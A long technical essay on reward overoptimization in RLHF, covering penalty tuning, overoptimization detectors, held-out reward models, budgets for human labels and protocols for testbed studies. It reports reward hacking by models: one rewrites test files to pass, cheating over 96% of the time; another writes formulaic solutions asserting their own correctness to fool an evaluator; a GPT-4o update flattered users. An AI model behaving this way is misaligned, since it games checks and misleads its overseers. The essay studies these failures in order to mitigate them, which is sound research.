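The initial policy scores −2.28, and a policy trained without a penalty scores −57.38. A developer whose estimate led to a weight of 0.2 or 0.5 would have done well without seeing any gold reward after the estimate. At 0.1, the median is still good, but the large spread means that at least one run failed badly. The weight an oracle would choose is only a factor of two away from 0.1, and a search that compared only medians could choose a weight that risks such a failure.

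Across all the environments, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the chi-squared penalty seemed to work over a wider range of weights than a KL penalty. They also found that it helped to measure how far the policy had moved by the situations it reaches, instead of only by the actions it takes. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the initial policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. Even at its best weight, a penalty on actions didn't improve on the initial policy. The KL version reached a true reward of −73.4, against −72.6 for the initial policy. The best penalty on situations and actions together reached −47.6. This gap isn't due to oracle selection, because both penalties benefited from it.

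For a language model that answers one prompt at a time, the two ways of measuring are equivalent. In this experiment, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters and the gold model had 8 billion. At their best weights, the chi-squared penalty reached a gold reward of 16.94 and the KL penalty reached 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the initial policy and 9.16 for training without a penalty. The difference between the two penalties is small. The researchers penalized the divergence itself instead of its square root, so the weight from the formula doesn't apply directly, and they found their value of 0.0008 by searching.

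They then compared the winning settings using GPT-4o-mini as a judge, which had played no part in the selection. Against the initial policy, the median win rate was 52.8% for chi-squared and 51.5% for KL. Across the five seeds, the chi-squared penalty's win rate stayed between 52.0% and 54.0%, while the KL penalty's ranged from 11.9% to 53.8%, so at least one KL run failed badly at the coefficient that gold reward had picked as best. The chi-squared penalty's greater stability is a more convincing benefit than its small lead in median win rate.

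### Angles instead of correlations

Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule, which lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, has much the same geometry. In their small decision problems, each policy is a point and each reward function is a direction in which reward rises. The developer supplies an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's. Any policy change within $90^\circ - \theta$ of the proxy's direction must then raise the true reward. Training stops when the next change would fall outside that range.

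A correlation is the cosine of an angle, so $r = 0.8$ corresponds to 37°. A policy change within 90° − 37° = 53° of the proxy's direction would be safe, and one at 60° might not be. Laidlaw and colleagues' lower bound is positive under exactly this condition if one weights each answer by how often the initial policy gives it. The main difference is that their bound applies to the total change since the start of training, while the stopping rule applies to the next step.

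The experiments with the stopping rule could not test how well a developer would choose the angle, because the researchers had generated both reward functions and could calculate the angle between them. A developer would have to estimate it from true labels, and the proof that the rule avoids a decline only applies if the true angle is no larger than the limit. Adding a safety margin for this reason would make the rule stop even earlier and probably lose more reward.

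*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy for the worst case among all reward functions that have a given correlation with the proxy, instead of penalizing distance from the initial policy. If the true reward is a linear function of known features, this set is smaller and the resulting policies are better. In experiments, this approach had consistently better worst-case returns than the method from *Correlated Proxies*.

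The worst case in that family depends on the proxy and on $r$, so a developer could use it to compare policies without gold scores. But like the other two methods, it requires a value for $r$. A policy with a better worst case also won't necessarily do better on the true reward, which may be far from the worst member of the family.

### A detector inside the reward model

A different approach is to look for signs of overoptimization in the policy's answers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* describes the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), which measures how many of a policy's answers look unlike anything the initial policy would write.

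It needs a special reward model, InfoRM. Like any reward model, InfoRM turns an answer into a list of numbers before scoring it, but its training penalizes information in that list that does not help predict people's preferences, such as quirks of style. A weight $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty.

The developer then collects answers from the initial policy and computes the average list $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. For a new answer with list $s$, the Mahalanobis distance is

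$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-\mu)}$$

This measures distance in units of the normal variation in each direction, so a small shift in a number that usually varies little can count as more unusual than a large shift in one that varies a lot. Zhang and colleagues' uncertainty estimate has a similar form but measures distance from the reward model's training data.

If the lists follow a multivariate normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per number in the list. The developer can then convert each distance into a p-value, the probability that the initial policy would produce an answer at least that far from the average. Answers with a p-value below a threshold such as 0.01 count as outliers, and the MOP is the share of answers that are outliers. With two numbers in the list, a threshold of 0.01 flags every answer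 at a distance above 3.03.

The initial policy should then have a MOP of about 1%. If MOP rises during training, the policy is increasingly writing answers that the initial policy would rarely write.

To tune the mitigation, the developer trains with several values of two settings, $\beta$ and the weight $\gamma$ of a penalty on the Mahalanobis distance during reinforcement learning, and discards the values that let the MOP climb. The recommendation of at least 0.1 for both settings came from this procedure. To stop early, the developer ends training when the MOP starts to rise. Both procedures use only the reward model and the policy's answers, but the developer still has to decide how large a rise to allow.

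The 0.01 threshold passes the circularity test because it is a conventional significance level that comes from the statistical model, not from gold scores. The claim that outliers are overoptimized answers is less independent because it relies on GPT-4's labels. The researchers asked GPT-4 to label answers that showed common patterns of reward hacking, and these answers had much larger distances than the others. The result held for four language models and 15 datasets, so it is less likely to be peculiar to one setup.

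GPT-4 also judged the final policies. With Llama 2 as the language model, a policy trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty beat one trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty on 66.3% of helpfulness prompts and lost on 9.6%. On harmlessness prompts it won 42.8% and lost 16.1%. Against a policy trained with InfoRM alone, it won 28.2% and lost 24.2% on helpfulness, and won 39.2% and lost 16.3% on harmlessness, so most of the improvement on helpfulness seems to come from InfoRM.

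These win rates measure the reward model and the penalty, not tuning with the MOP. They also rely on GPT-4's judgment, as does the detector's validation. If a policy learned to write answers that impressed GPT-4 without being better, GPT-4 would probably not label them as hacked or mark them down in the final comparison. Human ratings of a few hundred answers, some flagged and some not, would be a useful independent check.

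The detector may also flag good answers or miss exploitation of the proxy. Training is supposed to change the policy, so some good answers should be ones the initial policy would rarely have written. In these experiments the normal answers stayed close to the initial policy's, but a longer run or a weaker initial policy might produce good outliers too. A policy could also exploit the proxy by choosing longer or more confident answers that are well within the initial policy's range, without raising the MOP.

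An organisation that already has a reward model would also have to train a new one to use the MOP detector as described. The researchers found that hacked answers stood out in InfoRM's compressed lists but not in those of a standard reward model.

### Removing the setting

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* proposes a cautious reward model meant to make the KL coefficient unnecessary. If its good results without a KL penalty hold on new tasks, there is no KL coefficient to tune with the true reward, and it is simpler to compare the method with a baseline that has one.

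However, the tuning choice may only have moved from reinforcement learning to the fine-tuning of the reward model. A reward model that is too cautious would give the policy no incentive to change, and one that is not cautious enough would leave the exploits in place, so researchers still have to decide how far to fine-tune it. If they decide by training policies and comparing their gold rewards, the leakage happens while they are building the reward model, and a reader who looks only at the reinforcement learning settings will miss it.

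Fixing the recipe on one dataset and using it unchanged on another would show whether it has replaced the KL coefficient. If the policies still do well with no penalty, it has. If the new dataset needs a different degree of caution, the developer must again choose a number without a gold reward, and each attempt requires retraining a reward model, which takes longer than changing a KL coefficient.

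## What can held-out reward models and a few true labels do?

A developer can train a second reward model on held-out preference data and use it only to evaluate the policy, or pay people to rate a limited number of answers. Either method can help the developer choose a stopping point or a penalty without gold-reward leakage.

### Checking one reward model with another

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic trained an early assistant. They split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one, the train model, and scored the policies' answers with the other, the test model, which was held out because no policy learned from its scores.

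The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the train model scored the policy higher than the test model did. The researchers repeated this with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and checked each with test models of seven sizes. Larger reward models were harder to exploit, and larger test models separated the policies more clearly.

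Each reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so Bai and colleagues scored a fixed set of several thousand answers with each model and subtracted that model's average from its other scores before comparing them.

A developer could use the second model for early stopping, by training against one model and stopping where the second model's score peaks, as with an ordinary validation set. Because the second score is not part of the reward, training does not push the policy toward the second model's particular mistakes. Choosing the best of 20 checkpoints by that score selects for those mistakes slightly, but far less than thousands of training steps on it would.

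A more cautious rule is to stop as soon as the two scores separate. The gap shows the proxy has begun to overestimate the policy's improvement, but the policy may still be improving. Bai and colleagues report that the test model's score was lower than the train model's after the split, but they do not report that it fell. No study appears to have measured how much gold reward either rule loses.

Splitting the data also weakens both reward models, though perhaps only slightly. In Bai and colleagues' rough fit for helpfulness data, halving the number of comparisons lowers a reward model's accuracy by at most about one percentage point. A developer can recover the loss by training a final reward model on all the data and stopping at the KL distance chosen using the check. That distance will probably be a little short, because gold reward tends to peak later with a better reward model, but stopping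 slightly early does less harm than stopping late.

### Errors that both models share

A second reward model can only reveal mistakes that the first one does not share. To see why, write each model's score as the gold reward $G$, plus an error $S$ that both models share, plus an error $E$ of its own:

$$R_{\text{train}} = G + S + E_{\text{train}} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{test}} = G + S + E_{\text{test}}$$

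Training against the first model raises $S$ and $E_{\text{train}}$ along with any real improvement. It doesn't push $E_{\text{test}}$ in either direction, so that error stays near zero on average. The gap between the two scores is then about $E_{\text{train}}$, and the shared error cancels out. The following numbers are invented:

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 1.0 | 0.6 |
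| Shared error | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Train model's own error | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Train model's score | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Test model's score | 2.2 | 2.6 |

If the gold reward has fallen but the test model's score has risen, a developer who waits for the test score to peak will stop too late. Bai and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive because the two reward models may fail in correlated ways.

One source of shared error is the base model that both reward models start from. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured its effect in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then trained five reward models from each copy, again varying the seed, which gave 25 for each task and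 size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary held-out comparisons. For example, the smallest summarization models averaged 65.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

Each reward model then picked the best of up to 64 answers, and the other models scored its picks. At all three sizes, models built from the same pretrained copy as the model that picked the answers scored them higher than models built from different copies did. Bai and colleagues' two reward models had the same pretraining data, so Eisenstein and colleagues suspect the split understated the overoptimization.

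The experiment gives only a lower bound on the shared error because it compares reward models with one another, not with the truth. Separately pretrained models still learned from the same preference data and could make the same mistakes. Ensembles of these models did not remove all of the mistakes. Policies trained for helpfulness still overused formulaic answer formats, and policies trained for summary quality still wrote summaries that were too long.

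Reward models can also share errors because of gaps in the preference data. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful answers and, at each turn, to choose the more harmful of two responses. The data therefore had many examples of what to avoid but none of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request. Some early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Both halves of a random split would have this gap, so a second reward model trained on the other half would probably have scored these replies highly too.

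The error can also come from the people who give the ratings. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that used a reward based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model agreed with almost anything users told it, and OpenAI withdrew it three days after release. Offline tests had looked good and live users had preferred the update in A/B tests, though expert testers had said that it felt off. A held-out reward model trained on the same users' ratings would probably have scored the update well, and collecting more of their ratings would not have exposed the problem.

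Even models from different organisations can share weaknesses. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, without using the correct answers as a reward. The reward was instead an evaluator model's log-probability of replying "Yes" when shown a solution and asked "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did in training on the correct answers. But when they trained for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic text asserting that the answer was correct.

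Averaging the judgments of four evaluators from four developers made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had trained against all four, so the experiment doesn't show whether a fifth evaluator, held out from training, would have detected the collapse. But most of the four accepted the same bad solutions, which suggests that using a different developer's model doesn't guarantee an independent check.

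### What a human check costs

Human raters can catch some of the errors that reward models share, at a cost that a developer can calculate in advance. Suppose that raters compare answers from two checkpoints and prefer the newer one with probability $p$. To distinguish $p$ from 50%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of comparisons required is

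$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

Halving the difference between the win rate and 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. Rater error also raises this number because it pulls the measured win rate toward 50%. If raters pick the wrong answer a quarter of the time, a true win rate of 60% appears as 55%, and the comparisons needed rise from 190 to 780.

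Each checkpoint needs its own set of comparisons. Checking 20 checkpoints for differences of 55% to 45% takes 15,600 comparisons. Bai and colleagues' base dataset for training a helpfulness reward model had about 44,000, enough to check only nine checkpoints for differences of 52% to 48%. Running 20 separate tests also gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when no checkpoint differs from its reference. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that developers pause training and ask human raters, which would run into the same problems.

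A developer rarely needs to detect the smallest differences. If gold reward has a single peak, the developer can compare two checkpoints that are far apart and use the result to narrow the range that contains the peak. Four rounds of 780 comparisons total about 3,100. The last few checkpoints may be too similar to tell apart, but choosing the wrong one then loses little gold reward because the curve is flat near its peak. Signals that need no labels can also suggest which checkpoints to compare.

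Human ratings may also disagree with reward model scores for reasons other than overoptimization. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with pairs of checkpoints and choose the better response at each turn. The policy improved during training, but much less than its reward model predicted. A significant part of the gap arose because the reward model had scored replies to existing conversations written by other models, while in the crowdworkers' chats the checkpoints had also written the earlier turns. A developer who blamed the whole gap on the reward model might stop training too soon.

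### Stopping when an evaluation falls

A developer can watch for a trend instead of testing each checkpoint precisely. The rule in *EvalStop* ends a training job after a downstream evaluation score falls twice in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint. It had a low false-alarm rate in simulated runs where the score was only slightly noisy, and the researchers also tested it with more noise.

The noise levels can be translated into label costs if one treats the evaluation score as a win rate against a fixed reference model. A win rate from $n$ comparisons has a standard error of at most $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so a standard error of 0.05 corresponds to about 100 comparisons:

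| Standard deviation of the noise | Comparisons per evaluation | Overoptimized runs caught | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 280 | 97.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.08 | 40 | 77.4% | 11.6% |
| 0.12 | 17 | 69.6% | 14.0% |

By default, the simulation evaluates each job after every 15% of its training, or about six times. With 100 comparisons per evaluation, a run would need only about 600 labels, fewer than one precise test of a 55% win rate requires. So few labels can be enough because scores in overoptimized runs fall by 0.1 to 0.3 after the peak, which is like a win rate dropping from 60% to between 50% and 30%. A slow decline of two percentage points would be much harder to catch.

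The choice of two falls matters too. With a threshold of one, the rule stopped 127 of the 200 simulated jobs, compared with 93 at the default, and some of the extra stops were probably false alarms. With a threshold of four, it stopped at most two jobs, because the peak comes more than halfway through training, leaving too few evaluations for four falls. The rule saved 24% of the planned computing time when evaluations came at intervals of 5%, but less than 1% at intervals of 30%. The researchers chose two falls after seeing results on simulated runs whose true state they knew, so a developer would have to trust that real runs resemble the simulated ones.

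### Putting true labels into training

Labels can also change what the policy learns. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies for overoptimization by what true-reward signal each one needs and when.

Their task is an arithmetic puzzle in two program files, one for the solution and one for the tests. The proxy reward is 1 if the tests pass. The true reward is 1 if the arithmetic is correct and follows the rules. A model can therefore earn the proxy reward by rewriting the tests or the puzzle. A stronger model wrote 16,000 example solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2% of those cheated. After training on these examples and then on the proxy reward, a 7-billion-parameter model cheated more than 96% of the time.

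| Remedy | Signal needed | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove cheating examples | Exact check of each example | Once, before reinforcement learning | Cheating near zero; true reward about 0.78, the highest of any remedy |
| Lower the reward for cheating | Detector for edited files | On every answer | Cheating below 20%; true reward recovers and keeps improving |
| Train on true reward directly | Exact check of each answer | On every answer | Not among the remedies compared |

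The other remedies used prompts. Telling the model not to tamper with the tests cut cheating fastest, but the stricter wording reduced true reward to zero and the milder wording left it near 0.4. Asking the model to cheat during training and dropping the request afterwards also reduced cheating. This lowered true reward early on, but it partly recovered.

The puzzle's exact check takes almost no effort. If people had to do the checking, filtering the examples would take 15,599 judgments, about the same as testing 20 checkpoints at 780 comparisons each. Reinforcement learning used 4,000 problems five times each, so training directly on true reward would take at least 20,000 judgments. The filter's labels can also be reused in every later run that starts from the same examples.

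In this environment, the file detector is nearly equivalent to an exact check. A solution that passes the tests without any tampering is correct, so the detector and the tests together reveal the true reward. A reward model trained on human preferences has no such detector, because nothing in a long, flattering answer corresponds to an edited file. Khalifa and colleagues do not claim that their results cover such reward models, and they tested the remedies on only one model. The filter can't stop cheating that starts during reinforcement learning, which happened with two of the eight models that they trained without any examples.

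Rentschler and Roberts used true labels more sparingly. They repeated their long training run but showed the evaluator the correct answer for a fraction of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable with answers in 10% of evaluations and declined slightly with answers in 1%, without the late collapse. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so 1% is roughly 75 answers if the same problems had answers throughout training.

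They suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's judgment of correctness. The form of the reward may also matter. Suppose the evaluator gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99 for a persuasive wrong solution and 0.95 for an honest correct one. The log-probabilities differ by only 0.04 in favor of the wrong one. Suppose also that the wrong solution's probability falls to 0.001 when the evaluator is given the correct answer. The honest solution then leads by 6.9, which outweighs its small disadvantage elsewhere even if only 1% of evaluations include the answer. If the reward were the probability itself, the honest solution's lead would be at most 1. In this example, including the answer in 1% of evaluations would then not be enough, though 10% would be.

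This experiment covers one kind of problem and one 4-billion-parameter policy, and the paper plots the results as curves without giving exact figures in the text. Math answers are unusually good labels because they are short, exact and settled. A human preference between two essays gives much less information about what is wrong with the worse one, so it is unclear whether 1% would be enough for essays.

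### Stopping labels or training labels

Rentschler and Roberts note that stopping early on validation accuracy would also have avoided the collapse, but would have left the evaluator just as easy to fool. The same trade-off applies to reward models. Labels can be used to decide when to stop, which helps find the peak of a gold-reward curve, or to retrain the reward model, which can raise the peak.

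With the constants used earlier, gold reward in the reinforcement learning formula peaks at 1.36. If retraining on new labels reduces $\beta$ by a tenth, from 0.5 to 0.45, the peak rises to 1.53. A developer who keeps the old stopping distance still gets about 1.50, a gain of 10%. Finding the exact peak gains only about 3% for a developer who already stops within 25% of the best distance, but far more for one who would have stopped at double that distance. Retraining is therefore the better use of labels when the stopping point is already roughly right.

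Adding 780 comparisons to a dataset of 44,000 enlarges it by less than 2%, which would raise the reward model's accuracy by about 0.03 percentage points on Bai and colleagues' fit. The same 780 comparisons can show whether the newer of two policy checkpoints is clearly worse. A small label budget is therefore better used to decide when to stop optimizing, unless the policy has found one recurring exploit that a few hundred labels could teach the reward model to score lower.

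Fresh labels probably help more than this fit implies, because they cover the answers the policy now writes, where the old reward model is least reliable. Bai and colleagues tested this with two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One contained only answers from their early models. The other was split about equally between those answers, answers selected by a reward model, and answers from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. They trained a reward model and then a policy from each dataset with identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the mixed data. This is good evidence for collecting labels on new answers, although the experiment did not compare retraining with choosing a better stopping point.

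A developer can use the same comparisons to check policies and to train the next reward model if the check comes first. Bai and colleagues showed crowdworkers several checkpoints at once and used the comparisons both to rank the checkpoints and as data for the next reward model. Once a reward model has trained on the comparisons, they are no longer independent evidence about policies trained against that model, so the next check needs new comparisons. If the raters cause the error, as users did when they preferred the flattering GPT-4o, the new labels also need to come from different people.

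## How should a testbed study tune and report a mitigation?

A researcher with a gold model can evaluate every checkpoint, but a developer who pays for labels has to choose a few. An experiment therefore predicts what the developer would get only if the researcher sets similar limits in advance.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) tuned without such limits in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their method gives an answer less weight during training if a small change to the reward model would reverse whether training makes that answer more likely. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning under a KL penalty, an uncertainty-weighted ensemble, AdvPO and Dai and colleagues' method. For every method, they chose the settings with the highest gold win rate on the evaluation prompts, and they mention no separate prompts for the final scores.

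These are the win rates against human-written summaries of Reddit posts, for a policy with 1 billion parameters:

| Method | End of training | Best point during training | End of training, independent judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with a KL penalty | 21.0% | 55.8% | 13.3% |
| New method | 60.0% | 62.1% | 43.7% |

The new method leads by 39 points at the end of training, but by only 6 if an oracle stops each run at its best point. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that ideal early stopping would recover the baseline's peak, but note that this peak is still below where their method finishes. A developer's gain would probably fall between 6 and 39 points, depending on how well they could choose a stopping point for the baseline.

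The independent judge, Gemma 3 27B, comes from a different model family than the gold model and ranked the methods in the same order, so the ranking doesn't depend on one particular gold model. But rescoring doesn't test the tuning, because the settings were still chosen using the original gold model's scores.

### The procedure

A researcher who wants to estimate what a developer would get could work as follows:

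1. Before computing any gold score, write down the values to try for each setting and the rule for choosing among them.
2. Do the same for every baseline, including plain early stopping, and allow each method the same number of gold evaluations.
3. Tune on one testbed, with its own gold model and prompts.
4. Freeze the chosen settings, in units that keep their meaning when the reward model changes.
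5. Train on a second testbed with a different gold model, different prompts and new seeds, and score the result once.
6. Publish every setting tried, the gold budget, and each method's gold reward against KL distance.
7. Label any result that relied on the second gold model to choose settings as an oracle result, which estimates an upper bound.

The first step matters because a grid can grow without anyone recording it. A researcher who tries three variance weights, finds the best one at the edge of the range and adds two more has searched five values, even if the paper lists only the final three. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) define a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each of its settings, and keep those ranges the same on every dataset. They argue that a researcher who changes the range from task to task is in effect proposing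 a different method for each one.

The selection rule must also specify how to combine results across seeds. In Laidlaw and colleagues' highway experiment, one penalty weight had a good median but at least one run that failed badly, so choosing by mean or by median could lead to different weights.

A grid fixed in advance may miss the best values. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for this. The researchers trained ten algorithms on 114 datasets of logged decisions, then compared how often the best 10% of trials and all trials had at least one setting within 5% of the edge of its range. If the best trials are near an edge more often than trials overall, the range is probably too narrow. The median difference was 0.1 percentage points, so the ranges had probably not limited the algorithms' performance.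 A researcher can run this check on the first testbed and widen the grid there, as long as nobody has yet looked at gold scores from the second.

Omi and colleagues also show why baselines need tuning. When they ran the original implementations with their developers' recommended settings, or the closest available, the algorithm BCQ did better than IQL across 49 datasets. After tuning, IQL did better.

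Ono and colleagues tuned their baselines unevenly. They tried six KL coefficients for ordinary training, four settings for AdvPO and three for Dai and colleagues' method, but they list no candidate values for the ensemble's penalty weight. The ensemble won 6.1% of comparisons, while the untrained policy won 15.7%. Coste and colleagues had found that ensembles help, so readers can't tell whether the ensemble fails on this testbed or was run with a bad penalty weight.

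New seeds are necessary because the best setting can depend on the seed. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found that this dependence can be strong, and they recommend separate seeds for tuning and testing. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that retesting gives an unbiased score for the chosen setting, but that the choice itself may have been wrong. If ten noisy runs per setting favour the second-best setting, the retest measures that setting accurately and understates what the method can do. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their whole domain generalization study three times, with new settings, starting weights and data splits, so that their error bars included luck in the selection.

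Tuning on several testbeds at once also helps reduce leakage. In reinforcement learning experiments with ten seeds or fewer, *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that selection bias was several times larger when researchers tuned separately for each environment than when they chose one setting for all environments. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) found a similar effect in image classifiers. The gap in test accuracy between oracle selection and ordinary selection, its measure of leakage, shrank as the number of test domains grew, because one setting cannot as easily fit the quirks of several domains. A researcher with three gold models could therefore tune jointly on two, test on the third, and rotate which one is held out.

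Step 6 includes the curve because a single score cannot show whether a mitigation improves on a well-chosen stopping point. The gold scores for the curve should come after the settings are final, and there can be many of them. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, estimated the best-of-*n* curve for a single reward model from 1,024 answers to each of 500 math problems, or 512,000 in total.

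### Moving a KL penalty to another reward model

The KL coefficient is the setting that researchers most often want to reuse, but copying its raw value is unreliable because its effect depends on the scale of the proxy reward. If a second reward model ranks the answers identically but gives scores ten times as large, the same policy requires a coefficient ten times as large.

Reward scales do vary this much. InstructGPT's best coefficients were about 0.01 to 0.02. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) used coefficients of 5, 50 and 500 because its reward was a negative mean squared error with a large magnitude.

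Ordinary reward models can also differ in scale, because the difference between two scores represents the log odds of a preference. When a gold model labels every pair consistently, training can keep increasing the score differences. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, the best-fitting difference for any pair is at most $\log(0.75/0.25)$, or 1.1. The same coefficient is therefore a stronger penalty for a model trained on noisy labels.

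One solution is to normalize the proxy reward first:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{r(x,y) - \mu}{s} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the proxy's scores for the initial policy's answers. A developer can compute both without gold reward. Suppose tuning on the first testbed gives a raw coefficient of 0.04, and $s$ is 0.8. The normalized coefficient is then 0.04/0.8 = 0.05. If $s$ is 3 on the second testbed, the equivalent raw coefficient is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15.

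The researcher should compute $s$ once, before training. If $s$ is updated as the scores spread out, the strength of the penalty changes during the run. Anyone who reuses the coefficient must also reuse the rest of the recipe. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) tested several ways of normalizing and clipping the signals in PPO, found that some of them conflict, and recommends against mixing them.

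Normalization corrects for a proxy's scale but not for its accuracy. Coste and colleagues' mean ensemble did best at a coefficient of 0.01 with clean labels and 0.1 with noisy labels. Noise should shrink the scores and so call for a smaller coefficient, but the best coefficient was larger, probably because a less accurate proxy needs a tighter limit. Ono and colleagues' best coefficient was 0.01 for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy and 0.1 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, on the same task with the same gold model. They do not report the scales of the two proxies, so it is unclear how much of the difference normalization would remove.

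The alternative is to transfer a KL target. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust the coefficient during training to hold the KL distance near a target value, raising it when the policy moves too far and lowering it when it moves too little. The target is in nats and doesn't depend on the reward's scale. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) similarly chooses the coefficient by the resulting KL distance, looking for a distance that preserves the helpfulness reward while the variety of the policy's output stays about constant. A developer could follow this rule with signals available during training.

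A KL target may still fail to transfer between models. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for two policy sizes. But *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports severe overoptimization in a 2.8-billion-parameter model at KL distances similar to those that models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters reached without immediate collapse. Answer length also matters because KL distance adds up over tokens. Ten nats is a much larger change per token over a 50-token summary than over a 500-token essay.

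Since neither unit is clearly better, a study could declare both versions in advance and report both on the second testbed. Reporting only the one with the better gold score would again be oracle selection.

### Reporting a small budget of trials

The procedure so far assumes that a developer has no true reward on the second testbed. Some developers could run a few trials, and Jackson and colleagues propose a way to report what a method achieves with that few. Fellows and colleagues used Jackson and colleagues' live tuner to measure the value of TOReL's choices.

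Jackson and colleagues evaluate offline reinforcement learning methods in two stages. First, they draw settings at random from each method's fixed range, train a policy with each, and record every policy's score on each of many episodes. They trained 20 policies per algorithm on each dataset.

Then they simulate a developer who has to choose among eight of these policies. Each trial reveals the score of one episode from one policy. An upper confidence bound bandit algorithm selects the next policy to try, favouring those that have scored well and those it has tried least. After every trial, the researchers record the true average score of the policy that currently looks best. They repeat the simulation 500 times with different sets of eight and plot the average of the recorded scores against the number of trials.

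The right-hand end of this curve, after very many trials, corresponds to what papers in the field usually report. The comparison changes when the rest of the curve is included. None of the ten algorithms did well on all nine datasets. ReBRAC was best at some number of trials on five datasets, and IQL on four. Three algorithms that learn a model of the environment never ranked above sixth on any dataset outside simulated locomotion, however many trials they were given, and they failed to beat behavioural cloning. Their original papers had evaluated them only on locomotion. Jackson and colleagues partly attribute this to overfitted settings, as one would expect when developers tune on one family of tasks and users apply the result to another.

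Some curves also dipped, meaning that a few more trials led to a worse choice. The cause was a group of policies with lower averages but higher best scores, which Jackson and colleagues call distractor policies. Suppose one policy always scores 90, and four others each score 120 a third of the time and 60 otherwise, for an average of 80. After one trial of each, there is an 80% chance that at least one of the four has scored 120 and looks best. More distractor policies make this mistake more likely, and repeated trials correct it.

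The same could happen with language models if a policy often exploits the proxy but sometimes writes an excellent answer. A researcher won't see the problem if a gold model scores a thousand answers per policy. To imitate a developer with few human ratings, the researcher would have to reveal the gold scores one answer at a time, as Jackson and colleagues did with episodes.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) includes a gold-query budget in its mitigation. The method combines several models and sets their weights using gold scores for up to $n$ answers to each of $k$ calibration prompts, so it needs at most $kn$ queries. With 50 prompts and 16 answers each, that would be 800. If the task has checkable answers, 50 reference answers are enough, because a program can use them to score every attempt. A reader can compare either number with what a particular developer could collect.

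### Counting runs and gold evaluations

A study might test an uncertainty-weighted ensemble with four KL coefficients, three variance weights, three seeds and two gold models, A and B. Each gold model has its own prompts and labels its own preference data. With 12 settings and three seeds, the ensemble needs 36 runs per gold model.

The baseline is ordinary PPO with a single proxy, the same four KL coefficients, and early stopping at three KL distances fixed in advance. It needs only 12 runs per gold model because each run can supply a policy at all three stopping points. That gives 36 policies to score, as many as the ensemble, so both methods choose among 12 settings using 36 gold evaluations.

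The cost of one gold evaluation depends on the number of answers. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) samples two answers to each of 512 prompts, which makes 1,024 scores per policy. The totals for both methods are then:

| Procedure | Training runs | Gold evaluations to choose settings | Further gold evaluations for final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
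| Oracle selection on A and on B | 96 | 144 | 0 |
| Tune on A, then test on B | 54 | 72, all on A | 6 |
| Four trials per method on A and on B | 28 | 16 | 12 |

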